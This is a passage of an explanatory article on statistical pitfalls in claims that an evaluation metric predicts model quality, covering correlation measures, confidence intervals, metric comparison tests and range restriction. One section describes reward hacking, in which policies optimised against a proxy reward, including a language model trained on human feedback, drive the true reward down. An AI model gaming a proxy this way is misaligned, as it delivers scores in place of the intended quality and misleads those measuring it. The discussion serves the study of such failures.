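# Statistical pitfalls in claims that an evaluation metric predicts downstream model quality

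## What it means to say that a metric predicts model quality

An evaluation metric is a score that developers compute to judge how good an AI model is. Much of what they want to know is expensive to measure. Human ratings of thousands of answers cost money and take weeks, and the only direct way to learn how a model will perform after a long training run is to pay for the run. So researchers look for a cheaper score to use instead. They usually defend it with a correlation, meaning that among models they have measured both ways, those with higher scores on the cheaper measure also tend to do better on the expensive one.

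Suppose a team builds chatbots and wants them to get high average ratings from human raters. The team also has a language model that grades the same answers automatically at almost no cost. It collects both numbers for six of its chatbots and draws a scatter plot with one point per chatbot. Chatbots with higher automatic grades tend to have higher human ratings, so the team decides to stop using human raters. Here the automatic grade is the metric and the average human rating is the target. The statement that the metric predicts the target, with the plot as evidence, is a validation claim. A correlation in which each data point is a whole model, as in this plot, is a system-level correlation.

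Builders of a new benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) most commonly validate it by correlating models' scores on it with the same models' scores on an established benchmark, according to *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024).

### Putting a number on agreement

Suppose the team's six chatbots have these scores, invented for the purpose.

| Model | Metric (0–100) | Human rating (0–10) | Rank on metric | Rank on rating |
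|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 55 | 5.5 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 58 | 5.0 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 61 | 6.5 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 64 | 6.0 | 5 | 4 |
| F | 70 | 9.0 | 6 | 6 |

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how close the points lie to a straight line. With x for the metric, y for the target and a bar for an average,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The averages are 60 and 6. The numerator is 51 and the denominator is √(210 × 14.5), or about 55.2, so r is about 0.92. Model F accounts for 30 of the 51 because it is far above average on both scales.

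Spearman's correlation, ρ, is Pearson's formula applied to ranks, so it ignores the distances between scores. Without ties it reduces to ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the gap between a model's two ranks. B, C, D and E are each one place off, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89.

Kendall's correlation, τ, compares how the metric and the raters order each pair of models. Six models form 15 pairs. The metric puts 13 of them in the same order as the raters and reverses two, B–C and D–E, so τ = (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, 13/15, or 0.87. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) shows that without ties, τ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so the two carry the same information. A metric that ordered pairs by coin flip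 would average 0.5 on pairwise accuracy and zero on τ. Ties are common when comparing single outputs, and *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) proposes counting a correctly predicted tie as a success.

The same six points therefore give 0.92, 0.89, 0.87 or 0.73, depending on the measure, so a reader who sees "0.87" in an abstract needs to know which measure it is. Perlitz and colleagues found a consistent gap between Pearson and Kendall values across many pairs of benchmarks, and they criticise the habit of using the same cut-off for "high agreement" for every measure.

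There is no settled measure of how well a metric agrees with human judgement. Thompson and colleagues describe how the organisers of the metrics competition at WMT, the annual machine-translation conference, have changed theirs. They used Spearman until 2013, then moved to Pearson because Spearman penalises a swap of two nearly equal systems as heavily as a swap of two very different ones. In 2021 they moved to pairwise accuracy, partly because a single outlying system could dominate Pearson. Pairwise accuracy, like Spearman, ignores the size of differences, and in 2024 they adopted soft pairwise accuracy, which gives partial credit. For each pair of systems it takes two p-values, one from the human scores and one from the metric. Each is the share of random reshufflings of the two systems' scores that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. The credit for the pair is one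 minus the gap between the p-values. If the human scores favour neither system (p = 0.5) and the metric's scores strongly favour one (p = 0.01), the metric gets 0.51 for that pair, where plain pairwise accuracy would give either 1 or 0.

### Single outputs and whole models

A metric can also agree with people about individual answers, which is a different property. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives both calculations. The system-level correlation is r = Corr(x̄, ȳ), where x̄ and ȳ contain each model's average scores over all n prompts, with one entry per model. The output-level correlation is r = (1/n) Σ Corr(xᵢ, yᵢ), the average of the correlations calculated separately for each prompt i from the scores of its competing answers.

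A metric can agree with human raters on most prompts and still rank two models wrongly, while a metric that agrees less often can rank them correctly. Suppose models P and Q answer 1,000 prompts, and human raters prefer P's answer on 600 and Q's on the other 400. One automatic judge agrees with the raters on 880 prompts, but all 120 of its errors favour Q. It therefore counts 480 wins for P and 520 for Q, and ranks the worse model first. A second judge errs at random on 30% of the prompts, so it agrees with the raters on only about 700. It still gives P about 540 wins (70% of 600 plus 30% of 400) and ranks the models correctly. Random errors partly cancel when averaged over many prompts, but errors that consistently favour one model do not.

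In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) make this argument about language-model judges and reward models, which score outputs for selection or training. They tested 48 judge set-ups on the answers of 63 systems and found that the judges that were better at scoring single answers were not always better at ranking systems. Machine translation researchers have known about this discrepancy for years. BLEU, a metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, correlated above 0.9 with human ratings of whole systems translating into English, but below 0.5 with ratings of single sentences, according to figures in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* (2019).

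*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured both levels of agreement on the same data. Five language models re-judged 4,000 head-to-head comparisons among nine chat systems, each already decided by the vote of one user of the website Chatbot Arena. Output-level agreement was measured with Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a κ of only 0.27, but its ranking of the nine systems matched the voters' ranking with a τ of 0.89, which means it put 34 of 36 pairs in the same order as the voters. Claude Opus 5.5 had a κ of 0.20 and a τ of 0.67, and GPT-6 Luna had a κ of 0.05 and a τ of 0.17. The κ values are low partly because each comparison has only one vote, and one person's taste is noisy.

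Which level matters depends on how the metric is used. Picking the best of ten answers to show a user requires output-level agreement, while deciding which model to release requires system-level agreement. Most validation claims concern the release decision.

### Four claims of rising strength

"The metric predicts quality" can mean at least four things:

1. The metric tracks the target across existing models.
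2. It ranks new models correctly.
3. It separates close rivals.
4. Raising the metric raises the target.

The scatter plot is direct evidence only about tracking, and even for tracking, six points are consistent with a wide range of true correlations. Tracking is also the least useful of the four. The team already has human ratings for its six models, so it does not need a metric to compare them. The plot is useful only if the pattern extends to models without ratings.

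To show that a metric predicts model quality, a team has to test it on models that played no part in choosing or tuning it, and preferably on models built differently from those that did. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran such a test on 23 models from six families, asking whether scores on well-known commonsense benchmarks predict performance on eight tasks that require implicit reasoning about people and events. They fitted a regression on five families, predicted the models of the sixth, and repeated this for each family in turn. They checked whether adding the commonsense scores improved on a prediction from model size and three unrelated benchmarks. It did so consistently for only a few tasks, chiefly one about characters' false beliefs and one about the physical plausibility of stories, and sarcasm remained hard to predict. Because they had only six families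 to leave out, Gevers and Daelemans call the result descriptive, which seems right.

A correlation measured on existing models is most likely to fail for new kinds of model. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, note that automatic metrics scored GPT-3's summaries far below those of the best earlier systems, which were trained specifically for summarisation, while human judges preferred GPT-3's. Nobody could have predicted this from a correlation over the earlier systems. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing benchmark scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, reports a milder form of the problem. How hard a score is to predict depends partly on whether similar models are already in the data and on how recent they are.

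A metric that ranks new models well overall may still be no help with the choice developers face most often, between two versions of nearly equal quality. In the invented table, the metric orders 13 of the 15 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 87%. It orders all ten pairs of models that are not adjacent in the metric's ranking correctly, but only three of the five adjacent pairs. Its accuracy on these harder pairs is therefore 60%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

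To show that a metric can rank closely matched systems, a study has to test it on closely matched systems. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, recomputed correlations using only pairs of summarisation systems with similar metric scores. For BERTScore, which compares a summary with a reference through a language model's internal representations, τ fell from 0.77 on all pairs to 0.42 on the closest fifth. For ROUGE, which counts shared words, they looked at pairs up to half a point apart, because half a point was the average improvement that recent papers had reported. On those pairs, τ was 0.08 on one dataset and zero on the other. These estimates are rough, because few pairs lie that close together and the human ratings are noisy.

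The claim that raising the metric raises the target is causal, so testing it requires an experiment that changes a model to raise its metric and then measures the target. A scatter plot of existing models is not enough, because a third factor, such as model size, may have raised both numbers. Raising the metric in some other way might then not change the target. Training a model against the metric, or using it to pick the best of hundreds of candidates, also favors models whose metric scores overstate their performance on the target.

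In reinforcement learning, a policy (the model in training) learns to collect as much reward as it can. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that some base policy encounters. In a simulated road network, average vehicle speed is a proxy for short commutes because the two go together under ordinary driving. When the researchers trained a policy to maximise the proxy, the correlation broke down and the true reward ended up lower than under the base policy. The same happened in simulations of pandemic control and blood-glucose regulation, and in training a language model on human feedback. The data points in these experiments are individual situations and actions, not whole models, so the result carries over to system-level correlations only by analogy. But the mechanism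 is general. Optimisation moved the policy away from the situations and actions over which the correlation held.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that optimising a policy for a proxy correlated with the true reward can still increase the true reward if a penalty keeps the policy close to the base policy, and that a stronger correlation permits a weaker penalty. A claim that a metric predicts quality may well hold when models are optimised lightly for that metric but fail when they are optimised heavily for it.

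### Significance and construct validity

Two other questions often appear in the same papers. One is whether a difference in score between two models is statistically significant. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, use δᴹ for the true difference between two systems on the metric and δᴴ for the true difference in human judgment. A significance test on metric scores, like the reshuffling test above, concerns whether the observed gap reflects a nonzero δᴹ or chance in the choice of test prompts. A validation claim concerns whether δᴹ and δᴴ have the same sign. More prompts settle the first question but don't help with the second, because a judge biased towards model Q will, with 100,000 prompts, put Q first with overwhelming significance whether or not humans prefer it.

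The other question is construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures the concept it is supposed to measure, such as "reasoning" or "safety". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Predicting a target is one kind of evidence for construct validity, but a score can predict a target without measuring the intended concept. Fixing a benchmark's flaws also doesn't necessarily make it predict better. Gevers and Daelemans included cleaned-up versions of their commonsense benchmarks, and the fixes mostly left the ranking of models unchanged and did not improve prediction.

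In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) obtained opposite answers from the same set of scores, which covered 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks stand in for paid professional work. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together, found no separate factor for those four. But describing each model by several factors predicted its held-out score on the professional benchmarks better than using a single general index. The advantage was modest, and it reversed when Zhu replaced linear prediction models with tree-based ones.

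### Reanalysis and replication

Later researchers can check a validation claim through reanalysis or replication. A reanalysis uses the existing scores for the original models, data and targets, perhaps with another correlation measure or a subset of the pairs. A replication collects new scores to test the claim on new models, data or targets. Deutsch and colleagues' work on close pairs is a reanalysis because they used two existing collections of human ratings.

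Other sciences draw a finer distinction. Horizons' *Reproducibility isn't everything* explains the terms used by SCORE, a large project on the credibility of social science. Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data and methods, robustness means getting a similar result from slightly different methods, and replicability means getting a similar result when the study is repeated. Here, reproducibility and robustness checks both count as reanalysis. Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* warns that reproducing a result does not guarantee that it will replicate. For example, a correlation between a metric and model quality can be reproduced exactly but fail to replicate because the original set of models was unrepresentative.

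Han and Kim's experiment illustrates how a replication can leave room for argument. Earlier work had suggested that judges who disagree with people on single answers still rank systems much as people do. In *JuStRank*, the ten best judges had τ values between 0.78 and 0.83. Han and Kim wrote down in advance that the median τ over their judges should exceed 0.8, then tested new judges on a new set of human votes. The median was 0.67, or 0.78 without the worst judge, so the claim failed by their own criterion. But the *JuStRank* figures are biased upward because they come from each judge's best configuration, and with nine systems, ranking just four more pairs the way people do would raise τ from 0.67 to 0.89.

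## How little a correlation over few models shows

In the invented example, the metric and the human ratings had a correlation of 0.92 across the team's six chatbots, but six other chatbots would have given a different value. A confidence interval shows how far 0.92 may plausibly be from the true correlation, which the team would find if it had an unlimited number of models of the same kind. A method for computing 95% intervals is correct if, over many repeated samples, 95% of its intervals contain the true correlation.

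The standard procedure for correlations comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. Sample correlations cannot exceed 1, so when the true correlation is high they bunch up below 1 and trail off on the other side. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale near 1, which makes the errors roughly symmetrical:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

With n models, z has a standard error (its typical error from sample to sample) of about 1/√(n − 3). The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of z, and r = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1) converts its endpoints back into correlations.

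A correlation of r = 0.8 over eight models has a Fisher-transformed value z of ½ ln 9, or 1.099, with a standard error of 1/√5, or 0.447. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.222 to 1.975, which converts to correlations from 0.22 to 0.96, so the true relationship could be anything from too weak to be useful to nearly perfect.

| Models | Standard error of z | 95% interval around r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
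| 8 | 0.447 | 0.22 to 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.243 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.146 | 0.67 to 0.88 |

For the six chatbots, the interval is 0.45 to 0.99. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes roughly four times as many.

Correlations over a handful of models are still common. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a study of when "System-1" decision models can replace language-model judges, compares models' positions on general leaderboards with their accuracy as judges. For one leaderboard, the correlation was 0.95 over nine models and fell to 0.78 over six when the researchers left out three related models. Fisher's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.99 for the first figure and −0.09 to 0.97 for the second. The second interval includes zero, so six models were too few to rule out a correlation of zero. In research on agent safety, one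 published correlation disappeared when researchers added more models.

The standard error needs a small adjustment for rank correlations. For Spearman's ρ it is larger by a factor of √(1 + ρ²/2), so a ρ of 0.8 over eight models has an interval of 0.09 to 0.97. For Kendall's τ the standard error is √(0.437/(n − 4)). Han and Kim's median judge had a τ of 0.67 over nine chat systems, which gives an interval from about 0.2 to 0.9 and includes the threshold of 0.8 they had set.

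### What the interval assumes

Fisher's formula assumes that the models are independent draws from the population the claim is about. Eight versions of one base model are not independent draws, and no formula can make a set of models chosen for convenience representative. The formula also assumes that the two scores jointly follow a normal distribution. If they do, it works well even for small samples. Humphreys, Puth and colleagues (2018), in *Underestimation of Pearson's product moment correlation statistic*, simulated normal data with ten observations per sample, and Fisher's intervals contained the true correlation in 94.8% to 96.4% of samples.

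Real collections of models often include an outlier, like chatbot F in the invented table. Without F, r falls from 0.92 to 0.82, and the interval for the remaining five chatbots runs from −0.22 to 0.99. *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis* discusses a similar case with 17 data points and r = 0.49. Fisher's formula gives an interval from 0.01 to 0.79, which barely excludes zero, but an interval that does not assume a normal distribution runs from −0.19 to 0.87.

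That second interval comes from the bootstrap, which treats the sample as if it were the population. To bootstrap over models, a researcher draws n models from the original n, allowing repeats, and recomputes the correlation. After the researcher repeats this several thousand times, the middle 95% of the correlations form the percentile interval. A large difference between this interval and Fisher's suggests that the data are not normally distributed.

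Bootstrapping does not make up for having few models. A resample of eight models contains on average only about five different ones. A third of the resamples of the six chatbots leave out F, and a resample with only two different chatbots always gives a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. The percentile interval also tends to be too narrow. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) calls the common practice of bootstrapping small samples and using classical formulas for large ones "backward". It reports that for the average of a heavily skewed quantity, the classical interval is more accurate than the bootstrap interval up to a sample size of 34. Humphreys and colleagues tested a refined bootstrap that corrects for bias and skew. With 20 observations, its 95% intervals contained the true correlation only 92% to 93% of the time.

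With fewer than about ten models, neither method is safe when the data look irregular. A researcher can still plot every point and report how r changes when each model is left out in turn.

### Why significant correlations run high

Many papers report a p-value instead of an interval. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true correlation were zero, and the usual threshold for significance is 0.05. For a correlation r over n models, the test statistic is t = r√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²). With eight models, |t| has to exceed 2.45, so |r| has to exceed 0.71. With 20 models, |r| has to exceed 0.44, and with 50 it has to exceed 0.28.

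Suppose that the true correlation is 0.5 and that many teams each test a metric on eight models. By Fisher's approximation, about a quarter of them will find a significant correlation. Apart from a rare strongly negative one, these correlations will all be above 0.71, and they will average about 0.8. If only the significant results are published, the literature will report correlations around 0.8 for metrics whose true correlation is 0.5, even if no team did anything wrong.

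A test's power is its probability of detecting a real effect, and low power makes the inflation large. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) presents evidence that underpowered experiments are widespread in natural language processing. The inflation comes from discarding the low correlations. Small samples alone do not cause it, since the sample correlation on average slightly underestimates the true one, as Humphreys and colleagues point out.

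Bertoldo, Zandonella Callegher and Altoè (2022), in *Designing Studies and Evaluating Research Results*, examine a neuroscience study of 13 participants that reported a correlation of 0.88 between people's distress at being excluded from a game and activity in one brain region. They calculated that if the true correlation were 0.25, which they considered more plausible, a study of this size would have a 13% chance of a significant result. Only correlations beyond 0.55 would be significant, and these would on average be 2.58 times too large. About 3% of them would have the wrong sign.

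The inflation of significant correlations shrinks slowly as samples grow. *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing* (Berner and Amrhein, 2022) reports simulations in which the true correlation was 0.45. With 20 observations per sample, about half the samples gave a significant result, and the median significant correlation was 27% too high. Significant estimates became reasonably accurate only at 50 to 60 observations.

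These exaggeration figures depend on a guess about the true correlation, so a sceptic can make any study look bad by guessing low. Toffalini and Altoè (2026) argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* that such ratios have fewer uses than researchers had recognised, although Altoè had earlier helped to promote them. The significance threshold can be calculated without guessing the true correlation. With eight models, r must reach 0.71 to be significant, so a published 0.75 is barely significant, and a correlation of 0.5 could not have been significant in a study of this size.

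### Whether one metric beats another

Papers that introduce a metric usually claim that it correlates better with human ratings than an older one. Testing each correlation separately against zero can be a badly misleading way to support that claim. With eight models, a correlation of 0.75 for the new metric is significant and one of 0.68 for the old metric is not, even though they differ by only 0.07. Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, add that almost any metric applied to whole documents correlates with human judgement significantly above zero, so passing that test is weak evidence of a metric's quality.

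Comparing the two confidence intervals does not work either, because the correlations use the same models and the same human ratings, so they are not independent. If the raters happened to be generous to one model, that error affects both correlations, and some of it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. How much cancels depends on how closely the two metrics agree.

Graham and Baldwin therefore recommended a test that the statistician Evan Williams published in 1959. Let a be the correlation of metric A with the target, b that of metric B with the target, and c the correlation between the two metrics. Then

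t = (a − b)√((n − 1)(1 + c)) / √(2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (a + b)²(1 − c)³/4)

where K = 1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc. The researcher compares t with a t distribution that has n − 3 degrees of freedom.

Suppose that, over eight models, metric A correlates with human ratings at 0.90, metric B correlates with them at 0.80, and the two metrics correlate with each other at 0.85. Then K is 0.0515, the numerator is 0.360 and the denominator is 0.383, so t is 0.94. If B were as good as A, A would lead by this much about 20% of the time. With the same three correlations, the lead would need at least 21 models to be significant at the one-sided 5% level. But if the two metrics correlated with each other at 0.97, t would be 2.89 and the probability about 2%, even with eight models. The separate confidence intervals would be the same in both eight-model cases, 0.53 to 0.98 for A and 0.22 to 0.96 for B.

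Graham and Baldwin applied the test to the metrics entered in the 2012 WMT competition, over seven language pairs. Only 34% of the metrics significantly outperformed BLEU for a given language pair, and none did so for all seven. For Spanish to English, the metric with the highest correlation was not significantly better than the next four. The share of metric pairs with a significant difference ranged from 3% (Czech to English) to 82% (English to French). WMT later adopted the test and declared a metric a winner if no other metric significantly outperformed it. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* notes that this produced nine joint winners for Chinese to English in 2017.

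Even with more data points, a large difference between two correlations may not be statistically significant. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) applied the Williams test to 40 dialogues. One human rater's scores had a correlation of 0.309 with a language model's scores and 0.015 with BLEU, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18).

The Williams test assumes normal data and detects little when the correlations are moderate. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, created a metric that was almost certainly worse than ROUGE by computing ROUGE on a random portion of each summary's words. Over 16 summarisation systems, the test almost never found the full version significantly better. They also compared translation metrics whose correlations averaged 0.9, and 81 of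 the 231 comparisons showed significant differences. When they shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, only three did.

They recommend a permutation test instead. It puts the two metrics on a common scale, randomly swaps their scores on individual summaries, and counts how often the shuffled metrics differ by more than the real ones. This test had the highest power in their simulation, but that alone doesn't prove it is better, because a test can also gain power by raising more false alarms. Using it, they found that only BERTScore and QAEval, which checks whether a summary answers questions drawn from a reference, improved on ROUGE in several settings. The safest reading of a "non-significant" result from eight or sixteen models is that the study could not tell the metrics apart.

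### Which models and which outputs

A system-level correlation has two sources of sampling error, because researchers test only some models and rate only some outputs. The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each prompt, and a bootstrap can resample the rows, the columns or both.

Resampling only the prompts in a bootstrap shows how the correlation would vary if the same models answered other prompts, while resampling only the models shows how it would vary with other models on the same prompts. Suppose a team rates eight models on 10,000 prompts each and finds r = 0.8. A bootstrap over prompts will give a very narrow interval, because each model's average is almost exact. But the claim that the metric will work on new models still rests on only eight models, and the interval for that claim is about 0.22 to 0.96. Readers therefore can't interpret an error bar unless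 the paper states what it resampled.

Deutsch and colleagues measured how much this matters on three collections of human-rated summaries. They randomly split the systems and the input documents in half, computed a 95% interval for the correlation on one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation on the other half. They repeated this 1,000 times for each method. The results below are for QAEval and system-level Pearson correlations.

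| Method | TAC 2008 (58 systems) | SummEval (16 systems) | REALSumm (25 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's formula | 72% | 87% | 85% |
| Bootstrap over inputs | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Bootstrap over systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Bootstrap over both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

They took 95% as the ideal and concluded that resampling both systems and inputs is best. That benchmark is too high, because the correlation in the held-out half has sampling error too. If the two halves err independently and by similar amounts, a correct 95% interval for the true correlation contains the other half's value only about 83% of the time. Against 83%, Fisher's formula and the bootstrap over systems did reasonably well, and resampling both gave intervals that were too wide on the two smaller collections. One likely reason is that it counts some of the rating noise twice, since the scores of the systems it resamples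 already contain that noise. The bootstrap over inputs gave intervals that were too narrow by either standard, because it misses the variation between systems, which was the larger source of error.

"A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods" bootstrapped over both systems and input documents to compute intervals for the agreement between common metrics and human ratings. For ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of adjacent words, Kendall's τ was between 0.49 and 0.74 on TAC 2008 and between −0.09 and 0.84 on SummEval. On the second interval, ROUGE-2 might put anywhere from under a tenth to just over half of system pairs in the wrong order. The true figure probably isn't at either extreme, as the paper notes, and the interval may be wider than necessary. But Fisher's formula also gives a wide interval, from 0.17 to 0.73 for a τ of 0.5 over 16 systems.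 SummEval was among the largest collections of its kind, so much of what researchers believed about summarisation metrics rested on evidence this imprecise.

Part of the error from outputs can be removed by running the metric on more of them. People had rated only 100 summaries per system, and researchers usually computed the metric on those same 100, although running it on all 11,490 documents in the test set takes very little compute. When Deutsch and colleagues ran it on the full set in their 2022 reanalysis, intervals from the bootstrap over inputs shrank by 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm. The human scores remained unstable, and two rankings of the same systems, each based on a different random draw of 100 documents, agreed with a τ of only about 0.8 to 0.85.

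### Noise in the human ratings

If human ratings are noisy, even a perfect metric will not correlate perfectly with them. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between models. If errors in the metric and the target are independent of each other,

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of metric × reliability of target)

Suppose models' true average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a ten-point scale, and single ratings of one model's answers have a standard deviation of 2.5. With 25 ratings per model, the variance of the true averages is 0.25 and the error variance is 2.5²/25, also 0.25. Reliability is therefore 0.5, and a flawless metric would correlate with the average observed ratings at about 0.71. That correlation rises to 0.89 with 100 ratings per model and to 0.99 with 1,000.

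Researchers often have too few ratings. Homan, Korn and colleagues found that even five to ten responses per item are not enough for many common metrics (*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, 2024). Metrics can be noisy too, especially when a language model assigns the scores. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates that differences between systems account for only 4.1% to 4.5% of the variance in judges' scores on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. Only adding judges reduces the error from a judge's consistent preference for particular systems, because that preference persists across prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, one judge needs 153 prompts to match the reliability of two judges with 30.

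Dividing the observed correlation by the square-root term estimates what it would be without noise. This requires caution with few models, because the reliabilities are themselves estimates. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* shows that an interval that accounts for this is necessarily wider than the usual one. Although noise tends to lower the correlation, it can raise it by chance over eight models. If people and the metric score the same few outputs, a model that happens to do well on those prompts will score well on both, which can also raise the correlation.

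### When a metric beats a small human study

Metrics can still be useful despite such wide intervals, because the alternative is usually a human study of limited size, which can also be wrong. Wei and Jia make this argument in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*. An average of human ratings is an unbiased estimate of what people think, but it varies a lot from sample to sample. A metric is biased but varies little, so if its bias is small, it may pick the better of two models more often than the human study does.

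Suppose that model P is truly two points better than Q on a 100-point scale, and that single ratings have a standard deviation of 25. With 100 ratings per model, the observed difference has a standard error of 25 × √(2/100), or 3.5 points, so a human study would rank Q first about 29% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about 510 ratings per model. A metric that orders 90% of such pairs correctly is therefore a better guide than a human study with fewer ratings than that.

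Wei and Jia measured how often metrics and human raters ordered pairs of systems differently, using translations into English from four years of the WMT competition, with 261 systems and 1,324 pairs. They used the bootstrap to divide each metric's errors into parts due to noisy human labels, the limited test set, and bias. BERTScore disagreed with the human ordering on 10.2% of pairs and BLEU on 14.1%. Most of this disagreement was due to bias, which accounted for 8.6 of BERTScore's 10.2 percentage points. With thousands of ratings per system, as at WMT, noisy labels explain little of a metric's error.

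With only its bias counted as error, BERTScore was as accurate as a human study with 600 ratings per system, or as 300 ratings from a hypothetical annotator who always gives each translation its correct average score. Even that annotator would need at least 10,000 judgements to reliably detect a one-point difference, and the top five Chinese-to-English systems in 2019 were less than three points apart.

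This shows that human evaluation isn't always better, but it doesn't show that metrics are trustworthy in general. On SummEval, the best metrics put 29.6% of system pairs in the wrong order, compared with 6.7% for a repeated human evaluation of the same size. The comparison is also valid only if the raters are unbiased. Some of the WMT ratings came from crowdworkers, who notice fewer errors than professional linguists and score translations differently. The figure of 600 ratings is an average over easy and hard pairs of systems from one competition. A team with a new kind of model can't know in advance whether its metric's bias will be as small.

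## How the choice of comparison models changes the result

In the invented example, the metric and the human ratings have a correlation of 0.92 across all six chatbots but only 0.60 across the middle four, B to E, although each chatbot's scores are the same in both calculations. The correlation is lower for B to E because they are closer in quality, so the metric's errors are larger relative to the real differences between them. Testing more models would make either figure more precise, but it would not settle which one the team should rely on, because that depends on which models the team will use the metric to compare.

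### Range restriction

The fall from 0.92 to 0.60 is an example of range restriction. Psychologists have long studied the problem because universities and employers see the later performance only of the applicants they accept. Let R be the correlation over a wide range of models, and let u be the metric's standard deviation in a narrower set divided by its standard deviation in the wide one. The correlation in the narrower set is then

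r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

If the correlation is 0.9 over a wide range of metric scores and the spread of those scores shrinks to a third, the correlation falls to 0.3/√(0.19 + 0.09), or about 0.57.

If the target is scaled so that its variance over the wide set is 1, the metric accounts for 0.81 of that variance and the remaining 0.19 is error. Cutting the spread of the metric to a third cuts the explained part to a ninth, 0.09, but leaves the error at 0.19. The metric now accounts for 0.09 out of 0.28, or 32%, so the correlation falls to √0.32, or 0.57. Pairwise accuracy also falls, from 86% to 69% if the scores are normally distributed in both sets. The typical error in predicting the target is √0.19, or 0.44, in both sets, so a paper that reports this error alongside the correlation gives readers a figure that depends much less on the range of models.

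The formula also works in reverse, and Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the version that psychologists use to estimate R from r:

R = (r/u) / √(1 − r² + r²/u²)

*Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, includes data for testing the formula. Among several hundred people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests, scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.66. Among those with SAT scores above 1200, the spread of SAT scores was about half as large (u = 0.51) and the correlation was 0.43. From those two numbers, the formula estimates a correlation of 0.68 for the full group, close to the actual 0.66.

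The wide-range figure is the right one for an admissions office, because its test has to sort all the applicants. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* reports that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it orders the students already admitted. AI developers are more likely to make the opposite mistake, validating a metric on models of very different quality and then using it to choose between two versions of the same model.

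The formula assumes that the metric and the target are related by a straight line, with equal scatter all along it. Pfaffel and colleagues note that corrected correlations are usually less biased than uncorrected ones even when these assumptions fail. The formula also assumes that selection was based on the metric itself. Often a team selects models by something else, such as their position on a public leaderboard. Let a and b be the correlations of the leaderboard score with the metric and with the target among the selected models, and let k be S²/s² − 1, where S and s are the standard deviations of the leaderboard score before and after selection. Then

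R = (r + abk) / √((1 + a²k)(1 + b²k))

If r is 0.3, a and b are both 0.5, and selection halved the spread of leaderboard scores, then k is 3 and R is 1.05/1.75, or 0.60. The metric's correlation with the target is then 0.60 over the full range, twice the 0.3 found among the leaders.

Selecting on the metric can shrink a correlation but cannot reverse its sign as long as the straight-line assumption holds. A reversal means something else differs between the two sets of models. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a reversal in the correlation between two benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (multistep reasoning). The rank correlation was −0.68 among 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Across models of widely different sizes, it was about +0.5 because larger models generally did better on both benchmarks.

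### Outliers

A set of models can also be too varied. Under the same formula, doubling the spread of metric scores raises a correlation from 0.5 to 0.76, so a team can raise its correlation by testing only very weak and very strong models.

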